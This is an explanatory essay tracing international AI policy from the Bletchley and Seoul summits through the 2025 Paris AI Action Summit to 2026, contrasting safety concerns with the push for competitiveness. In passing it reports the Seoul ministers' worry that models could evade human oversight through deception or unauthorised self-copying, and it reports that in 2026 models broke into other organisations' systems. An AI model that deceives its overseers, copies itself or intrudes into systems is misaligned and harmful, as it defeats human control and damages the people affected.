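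Wissing continued his criticism after the deal, complaining on 27 December that strict hurdles for large foundation models could disadvantage new entrants and smaller companies, according to Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* (2023). Yet all 27 member states, France included, endorsed the text in February 2024. The final law has the two tiers that the three governments had opposed. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Lawmakers also carried over Bletchley's phrase about unintended issues of control, so loss of control entered European law while the leaders of Europe's biggest economies were turning to other topics.

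### The Seoul summit

EU ministers gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the second AI summit opened in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session by video link. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the session lasted an hour and 42 minutes, and its theme referred to both the earlier AI Safety Summit and an "Innovative and Inclusive Future".

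In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) told the other leaders that Bletchley had been about safety and that he wanted to add innovation and inclusivity. The risks he named were a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. He still listed safety first among three tasks and promised a Korean AI safety institute. He listed innovation second, describing it as a "new growth engine for the global economy" that needed "free and open research and development".

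The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) reflects Yoon's plan. In it, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". Unlike the governments at Bletchley, they did not single out safety, though they also did not call the three goals equal or say which should give way in a conflict. They mentioned risks from AI without naming any, and wrote of "opportunities and challenges" where the Bletchley governments had written of catastrophic harm.

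The positions taken at Bletchley and Seoul overlapped. The governments at Bletchley had already recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The Seoul leaders built on Bletchley, noted the particular responsibility of frontier developers and attached a second document about the science of AI safety. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints that annex, which lists steps the leaders might take together, such as sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents. They also affirmed that safety is "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". A safety researcher could agree with that wording, but it treats safety as a means to innovation.

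Ministers, who met the next day, used the most serious language at Seoul. Representatives of 27 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier models could pose "severe risks". A model might give real help to terrorists or other groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley declaration had referred more vaguely to "unintended issues of control". The ministers wanted to work out, before the summit in France, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe if nothing were done to reduce them.

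| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 28 countries and the EU, including China | 10 countries and the EU, without China | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Gravest harm named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | "Severe risks", including help with chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Absent | Models that evade human oversight or copy themselves |
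| Place of innovation | A benefit, and a consideration for regulators | One of three inter-related goals | One of three inter-related priorities |

Concern about AI escaping control had therefore become more precise between the two summits, but it had moved from heads of government to their ministers. The documents that presidents and prime ministers endorsed did not show this change. The ministers also wrote of guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks", almost exactly the phrase Harris had used when she proposed widening the meaning of AI safety.

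China took part in person and joined the ministers' discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but it is not among the countries that agreed to their statement. Losing China's support mattered because any limit on frontier AI would need both leading AI powers to agree.

Sixteen companies made the most concrete promises of the summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which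 a model's severe risks would become intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe how it would keep the risks below them. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies undertook, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That promise came closer to a stop than anything in the earlier summit texts. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, welcomed the commitment "to halt their models where they present extreme risks". But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. The companies could also revise their approach if they publicly explained why. And if one company stopped work on a model, its rivals would not have to stop, which was the problem the pause letter was meant to solve. Bengio noted in the same comment that a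 voluntary commitment would need regulation alongside it.

There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four main developers had yet to provide that access. OpenAI had also just confirmed disbanding a team that worked on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, according to the Inquirer's *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more organisations that joined the Seoul commitments later, up to February 2025.

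Sunak still argued for safety, but as a way to gain AI's benefits. "To get the upside we must ensure it's safe," he said in the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. In an article with Yoon, he wrote of global standards that would "avoid a race to the bottom". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, thought the conversation had already moved on. In the government's press release, he was glad that since Bletchley both Britain and the industry had "increasingly focused on the most pressing concerns", such as misinformation, data security, bias and keeping people involved in decisions.

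In *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, saw some merit in the complaint that the added topics had diluted the summit. They also saw real progress, since Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own safety institutes. French officials told them that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit, already renamed the AI Action Summit. Macron had recently said France was in an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, and Allen and Adamson expected safety to become part of governance.

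### Draghi's report and the Competitiveness Compass

On 9 September 2024, Mario Draghi delivered *The future of European competitiveness*, the report von der Leyen had commissioned in her 2023 address. It was about Europe's slow growth, and Draghi saw AI as a large part of both the problem and the remedy. Household incomes per person had grown almost twice as fast in the United States as in the European Union since 2000, and he blamed this mostly on productivity. He argued that Europe had largely missed the first digital revolution, brought about by the internet, and was in danger of missing the next one, brought about by AI.

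Draghi estimated that the European Union needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year to catch up, or 4.4% to 4.7% of its output in 2023. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War, had amounted to 1% to 2% of output a year. He counted four European firms among the world's 50 largest technology companies. American developers had produced about 70% of foundation models since 2017. Of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States.

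Draghi proposed opening more of Europe's public supercomputers to AI companies and promoting the use of AI in industries where Europe was already strong, such as cars, energy and medicine. He criticized the AI Act as an example of European laws that try to prevent risks by telling companies how to operate. Some leading models already exceeded the Act's computing threshold for extra duties, which he saw as an obstacle to innovation, although lawmakers had intended the threshold to cover exactly those models.

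He also called Europe's position "an existential challenge", meaning that the European Union might lose its reason for being if it could no longer give its people prosperity and security. Sixteen months after Sunak and three company heads had used "existential" for what AI might do to humanity, Draghi used it for what might happen to Europe without more growth, and AI was now one possible source of that growth.

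Von der Leyen put competitiveness at the front of her programme before Draghi had finished his report, when she asked the European Parliament in July 2024 for a second term as Commission president. She also promised "AI factories", centres where start-ups could train models on public supercomputers, extending the offer in her 2023 address. On 27 November, as Parliament prepared to vote on her new commissioners, she announced that their first initiative would be a five-year economic plan called the Competitiveness Compass. It would be built on what she called the three pillars of the Draghi report: closing the innovation gap with the United States and China, combining decarbonisation with competitiveness, and reducing Europe's dependence on others.

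The Commission published the Compass on 29 January 2025. It included plans for AI "gigafactories", much larger computing centres for training the most complex models, and for a strategy to spread AI through industry. The Commission also promised to cut reporting burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The AI Act, which von der Leyen had presented as part of the answer to the risk she warned of in 2023, remained in force, and its duties for makers of large models were due to begin that August. She had not withdrawn her warning, but her new proposals focused on capacity and speed.

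The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had asked Bengio to prepare at Bletchley, came out on the same day as the Compass.

### Starmer's promise and his action plan

Keir Starmer took office in July 2024 with a firmer promise on AI than Sunak had ever made. Labour's election manifesto had pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech on 17 July, which set out the new government's programme, was cautious. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", but it listed no AI bill for the coming session. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a law would come the following year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety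 Institute more independence.

Starmer's government did not fund AI lavishly at first. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's ministers had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that no money had ever been set aside for them.

By the winter Starmer had decided to put growth first. On 13 January 2025 he launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan at University College London. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. He made 50 recommendations, and the government agreed to take all of them forward. Public computing capacity for AI would grow twentyfold by 2030. Data centres would get faster planning permission and access to electricity in "AI growth zones", the first of them at Culham in Oxfordshire. Three companies promised £14 billion of investment, which the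 government expected to create 13,250 jobs.

Most of Starmer's launch speech was about opportunity, much of it domestic. He described AI that would spot potholes, identify patients likely to miss hospital appointments, and help teachers plan lessons. He also talked about investment, growth zones, jobs, and Britain's chance to lead. He discussed risk only briefly, and the risk that worried him most was excessive caution. He argued that new technology provokes fear, that people afraid of a small risk often miss a huge opportunity, and that the far bigger danger was that bolder countries would leave Britain behind. He promised to test and understand AI before regulating it, so that the rules would be proportionate and based on science.

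That last promise was close to Sunak's position of October 2023. But Sunak had himself raised the possibility of losing control of AI, even though he played down the chance of it, whereas Starmer treated fear as a habit of mind for Britain to overcome.

Clifford recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute, and the government's written response kept open a consultation on a law about critical risks from the next generation of powerful models. So by January 2025 Starmer had not withdrawn his promise of binding rules, but he no longer led with it and had set no date for them.

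### Trump, Stargate and DeepSeek

Joe Biden also turned to building AI infrastructure in his last days in office. On 14 January 2025 he ordered the defence and energy departments to make federal land available for large AI data centres and the power plants to run them. His October 2023 order, which imposed reporting duties on the makers of powerful models, was revoked six days later.

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, within hours of becoming president. His party had promised this in its election platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The revocation removed the instruction to make developers report their training plans and safety tests. It also removed the only passage in a presidential order that treated a model's ability to evade human control as a reason to require reporting.

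Three days later Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It set a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and told officials to review all government actions taken under Biden's order and suspend or rescind any that obstructed the new policy. He also wanted AI systems to be free of "ideological bias". Biden had also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but he had presented leadership and safety as parts of the same policy, while the barriers Trump's order aimed to remove were largely safeguards.

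Between the two orders, on 21 January, Trump announced the Stargate project at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. The companies planned to invest $500 billion of private money in AI data centres in the United States over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, beginning in Texas. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help them generate the electricity they needed. Elon Musk, an adviser to Trump and the owner of a rival AI company, said publicly that the backers did not have the money, so the total is better treated as a goal than as funding already secured.

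The speakers at the White House promised that Stargate would create more than 100,000 American jobs, and they talked about cures for cancer. The plan was to build as fast as money and electricity allowed. Altman had signed the extinction statement, but it did not commit him to building more slowly.

On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, OpenAI's best publicly available model of the kind, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so many comparisons with American spending were misleading. Investors were still alarmed, and on 27 January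 Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost 17% of its value, or roughly $590 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any company in American history at that time.

Trump spoke about it that evening to Republican members of Congress in Florida. He called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also thought cheaper methods could be good news, because American companies could get the same results for less money. In China, Premier Li Qiang, formally the head of government, had invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with experts and business leaders on the day of R1's release.

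When Yoshua Bengio's safety report came out that week, he warned that DeepSeek's success with R1 meant a closer race between the leading developers. He said a close race is usually bad for safety, because a company with a comfortable lead has time to be careful.

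## February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit

France and India chaired the third international AI summit, which met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sunak had called the first the AI Safety Summit, but Macron called this one the AI Action Summit. Most of the measures that he and Ursula von der Leyen announced there were investments.

### Why "action" replaced "safety"

The French organisers wanted a broader meeting than Bletchley. In their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they promised "a week of tangible action" and wanted to make AI less mysterious, "in a shift from science fiction to reality". They had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and reported that people wanted to help design and govern AI rather than be "passive consumers of artificial intelligence".

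This is a fair point, because most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so for them a meeting about the safety of such models concerns products made elsewhere. It is less clear what the organisers meant by "science fiction". If they meant machines escaping human control, they were dismissing a risk that the French government had acknowledged at Bletchley.

Five working groups prepared the summit, covering AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety had no group of its own and came mainly under trust, but also under governance. The governance group brought together representatives of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, who met for seven months. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*,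 this group mapped the whole field, from technical standards to public policies, with safety frameworks as one item.

The summit was partly a trade fair. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* lists a cultural weekend, a Monday forum for businesses, researchers and artists, and a leaders' session on Tuesday. More than 100 other events took place that day, including a business day at the start-up campus Station F. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* judged that the meeting's breadth made agreement much harder but helped France attract interest and investment.

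Researchers discussed loss of control mostly at side events. The Tony Blair Institute hosted one on 10 February, where Yoshua Bengio and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, sat on a panel about the science of AI safety. Fu argued that AI safety governance should rise above geopolitical interference, according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*.

### Macron and von der Leyen on speed

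In a speech to investors, company heads and ministers on the evening of 10 February, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, for data centres and partnerships with large French companies (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). Much of the money was foreign. The United Arab Emirates had offered €30 billion to €50 billion for a data centre campus, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield had offered €20 billion.

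He said the total was "at the right scale" compared with recent American announcements, which must have meant Stargate. He was right relative to population, because the United States has about five times as many people as France, and a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion is $100 billion. But both totals were promises of future spending.

Macron's main selling point was electricity. France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, most of its power was nuclear, and his government had found 35 sites for data centres. Trump had promised to "drill, baby, drill" for oil and gas, and Macron answered with "plug, baby, plug". He also promised a "Notre-Dame approach" to permits for data centres. France had rebuilt the burnt cathedral in about five years by setting a deadline, putting one person in charge and simplifying the procedures.

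In the English part of the speech, Macron said "faster" six times, and near the end he said "Let's rush." He did not mention safety, but he promised to keep protecting copyright, human creativity and children. He left the topic of "smart regulation" for the leaders' session the next day.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit* reports that at that session Macron drew three messages from the summit: it was time for innovation and rapid acceleration, the world had to build trust, and international governance mattered. He also defended regulation as a way to help AI advance, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

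The change is easiest to see in von der Leyen, who drew different conclusions from almost the same observation in 2023 and 2025. In September 2023, after reading out the extinction statement, she argued that AI was moving faster than its developers had expected, which left a narrowing window to guide it responsibly. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025) again began with speed. She said in Paris that three new generations of more powerful models had come out since Bletchley, and that "some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time". This time she concluded that leaders needed a vision for AI, and then had to "act and accelerate Europe in getting there".

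Her premise was, if anything, more alarming than before, but she now worried about Europe's window to compete. She did not mention extinction, and told the audience that the race was "far from over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs".

She treated safety as largely settled. She said earlier summits had laid the groundwork and built "a shared consensus that AI will be safe". The governments at Bletchley had agreed that AI should be safe, not that it would be, and had warned of catastrophic harm in the same document.

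Von der Leyen still defended the AI Act, but mainly as a convenience. She said it gave 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones, and that "safety is in the interest of business". She immediately added that Europe had to "cut red tape" and would do so. *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports this promise directly after the American vice president's warning about regulation, so a reader could easily attribute both to him.

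Von der Leyen's main announcement was InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. The European AI Champions Initiative, a group of investors and companies, had already pledged €150 billion of this, and she offered to "top up" that sum by €50 billion. The total included a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). She compared the gigafactories to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because researchers and companies from many countries would share them. They would train "very large models", the kind that had prompted the warning she quoted in 2023.

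### Modi, Vance and Zhang

Narendra Modi, the co-chair, came closest to mentioning the researchers' fear. Near the end of his speech, as published on the prime minister's website, PM India, he said that "some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans". He presented this as other people's worry and reassured his audience that only humans hold the key to their shared future, adding that this responsibility should guide them. A researcher worried about loss of control would reply that humans might lose their power to decide that future.

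Most of Modi's address concerned the subjects he had raised in 2023. He opened by saying that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed people dominate its training data. He also talked about deepfakes, energy use and access for poorer countries, and called job losses AI's "most feared disruption". He wanted "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" because AI was developing and spreading at unprecedented speed, but he said governance also meant promoting innovation. India was building its own large language model, and Modi announced that the country would host the next summit, as PM India's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century* (2025) records.

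On his first foreign trip as US vice president, JD Vance told the leaders that he had not come to discuss AI safety, the subject of the first summit. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", that AI had to be free from ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers.

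US Vice President JD Vance was the only main speaker to discuss restricting AI development, and he rejected the idea. He argued that restrictions would unfairly help companies that were already ahead and would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories.

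Vance also questioned the motives of people who ask for regulation. He said they are "very often" companies with an established lead, so governments should ask whom a safety rule would benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because small rivals would have found it harder to get the government licences that Sam Altman had supported in 2023. But few signatories of the pause letter worked at the leading laboratories, which the proposed pause would have stopped first. The fact that a company gains from a warning also does not show whether the warning is true.

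Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but are tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and suggested thinking about AI in the same way. The comparison fits the risk of misuse by criminals or hostile states, but not the risk that nobody can control the AI.

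He added that this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters" and that it now had to be on opportunity. He did not say which concerns remained, though the rest of the speech suggests they were mostly about security. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from gaining "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". Brundage wrote in *Emergency blog post* that the speech's main themes were roughly what people had expected from the new administration.

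China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special representative. According to *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), a brief and general summary of his speech by the state news agency Xinhua, Zhang offered to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security" and share the results. He also recalled the governance initiative that Xi had announced in October 2023. The summary does not include that initiative's demand that AI remain under human control, though Zhang may have repeated it in the speech.

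| Speaker | Acknowledged extinction risk or loss of control? | Asked for safeguards? | Asked for slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron | No | Yes, rules that build trust | No; he wanted to go faster |
| Von der Leyen | No | Yes, the AI Act, with less red tape | No; she wanted Europe to accelerate |
| Modi | Only as a worry that "some people" have | Yes, global governance and standards | No |
| Vance | No | Only against theft and hostile states | No; he opposed restricting development |
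| Zhang, in summary | Not reported | Better global governance, without details | Not reported |

Macron and Modi are the only two in the table who lead a country's executive. In 2023, António Guterres had passed on the developers' warning of an existential threat. In Paris, he warned that some countries had too little AI, describing a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in remarks published by the United Nations.

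### What the leaders signed

The summit's final text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil are among them.

News reports gave different numbers of signatories, partly because the French presidency's first list contained errors. That list, in Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had 73 entries. It named Estonia twice, omitted Cambodia, and included the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po among the governments. The corrected list of 60 matches the French text in Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population*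 (2025). Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reported 61 countries plus the two unions, so a few may have joined late.

The signatories agreed on six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
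- innovation, without a few companies dominating the market
- good effects on work and sustainable growth
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

"Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority. Safety gets a little more space in a later paragraph, where the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in cooperation on safety, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They say they will themselves "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency.

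Information integrity (the problem of false or misleading content) is the only subject that the signatories name as a risk from AI. The words "catastrophic", "severe" and "control" do not appear, and neither do weapons or cyberattacks, though all of these subjects had come up in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. The signatories also leave out the thresholds for severe risk that ministers at Seoul had wanted to settle before the French summit, and do not explain what happened to that plan.

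The companies did somewhat better at meeting the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published safety frameworks in the days before the summit, though xAI's was a draft. Other signatories were late, and the leaders did not comment on either group.

The new parts of the statement were mostly practical. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governance.

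### The report prepared for the summit

Governments at Bletchley had commissioned an assessment of AI risks, which they were meant to discuss in Paris. Bengio led the first full edition of this assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts helped to write. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated an expert panel to advise on the report.

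The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI and include lost jobs, energy consumption, and dependence on a few companies or countries.

The International AI Safety Report found that experts agreed the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report did not recommend policies, but it described an "evidence dilemma" for politicians. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while one that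 waits for proof may be unprepared when a dangerous ability appears.

The experts had left the dilemma for heads of government to resolve, so it was a good subject for their meeting. But the Paris statement does not mention the report, and neither do the speeches by Modi, Vance and von der Leyen or Macron's address to investors. Von der Leyen came closest to the report's material on future capabilities, with a remark about models approaching human reasoning.

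Jobs, energy, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries appear as systemic risks in the experts' report and as priorities in the leaders' statement. The summit addressed many of the harms that come from AI working as intended and spreading unevenly. It largely left out weapons and loss of control, the two subjects that had given governments a reason to commission the report.

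### The British and American refusals

Keir Starmer did not attend the summit and sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. At first neither Britain nor the United States explained why it had not signed the declaration, and the Élysée suggested that more countries might join in the following hours, the Deccan Herald reported. Modi closed the meeting by saying the discussions had shown "unity in vision and unity in purpose" (Modi, 2025, *PM Modi’s Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*).

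Later that day, a government spokesperson explained why Britain had not signed, telling the BBC that it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street added that the declaration did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security".

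Ministers kept to this account. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, repeated it to the House of Lords on 26 February (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*), as did Fiona Twycross, a culture minister, in a letter that July (Twycross, 2025). Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, was vaguer. In a written answer of 7 March, she said only that Britain had been unable "to reach agreement on all parts of the declaration" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce.

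Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the statement Britain disagreed with. The government had complained about what the statement left out, and the text supports that complaint. The leaders did not mention weapons or cyberattacks, and a footnote in the Élysée version limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI.

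At Seoul, however, Sunak had co-chaired the leaders' session and endorsed a declaration that, like the Paris statement, named no specific risk. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported speculation that Starmer's government declined to sign mostly to stay close to Washington. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Downing Street denied any such motive, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", and no public evidence settles the question.

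The American government gave no official reason, as the Law Gazette noted. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* described the refusals as widening the gap between American and European economic policy. The best guide to American thinking is Vance's speech, in which he asked for a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it" and criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. If those were its reasons, the United States refused to sign because it disliked the direction of the text, while Britain refused because the text did not go far enough on governance and security. CSIS concluded that the two countries had refused "for very different reasons". The Law Gazette was more cautious, writing "apparently for contrary reasons".

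### Criticism and the French answer

Bengio wrote after the summit that its discussions of health and the environment had been useful, but that leaders needed to take the risks of frontier models much more seriously and had missed the chance to do so.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used similar words on the closing day, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to address security risks, prepare for economic disruption and make companies publish their safety policies. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Despite these concerns, he did not ask for slower development, and pursuing a democratic lead would make it harder to slow down.

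Altman, who had signed the same extinction statement in 2023, did not share this complaint. He argued in the French newspaper *Le Monde* that if Europe wanted growth and jobs, it should let its innovators build.

In Britain, critics were more concerned about the refusal to sign. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, told the BBC that it undercut the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. The objection is slightly odd, since signing would have committed Britain to very little on safety.

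The organisers had answered the safety researchers before the summit. Their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* presents AI as something for everyone to use and shape, and they could also point to the governance group, which had considered safety frameworks among many other topics. Macron's defence of rules in the leaders' session supported the same argument, that France had widened the discussion without abandoning regulation. This is a good reason to add topics, but it does not explain why the final statement was less specific about severe risks than the text France's representative had accepted at Seoul nine months earlier. After the United States and Britain refused to sign, French officials instead played down the declaration's importance, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*.

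### Two decisions within days

On 14 February, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, mainly to explore how AI could improve public services.

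Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the new name as a sign that other countries were following Vance in wanting to "reframe the conversation" (Richards). The name suited the new American mood, but the institute kept most of its work on risks of mass death, and its researchers continued to study loss of control. It dropped bias, which Sunak had originally included, so Kyle undid some of the widening of "AI safety" that Kamala Harris had argued for.

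In its 2025 work programme, dated 11 February, the day of von der Leyen's speech, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a safeguard it had proposed in September 2022. Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can see how the system works. The directive would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the fault had led to the system's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise.

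The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text, and it left open the possibility of another. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected strongly. The Commission must have drafted its programme before Vance spoke, and it had been promising lighter rules since 2023, although the timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to him. Legal liability had been among the pause letter's demands. Europeans could still claim compensation for defective software, including AI, under a revised product liability law adopted in 2024, but that law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not harms such as discrimination by a hiring system.

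## March 2025 to December 2026: competition, then renewed warnings about control

The priorities of the 2025 Paris summit lasted until the summer of 2026. Until then, Donald Trump's administration was clearing obstacles for American AI companies, the European Commission was trying to postpone part of its AI law, and leaders at the next summit, in India, talked mostly about access and development. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. By the end of September, representatives of 26 countries had called for control over frontier models, and in November the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point".

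### From Paris to New Delhi

On 23 July 2025, Trump's advisers published *Winning the Race*, the action plan he had ordered in January. They made more than 90 recommendations, mostly about helping companies innovate, building data centres and power plants, and selling American AI to allies. They argued that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and wanted to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

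America's AI Action Plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The reason was largely military, since the armed forces cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably when lives are at stake. The plan also called for government experts to test frontier models for dangers to national security. Much of that work would fall to the US AI Safety Institute that Kamala Harris had announced in London, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Part of the researchers' concern about control therefore remained in American policy, but as a problem of reliability.

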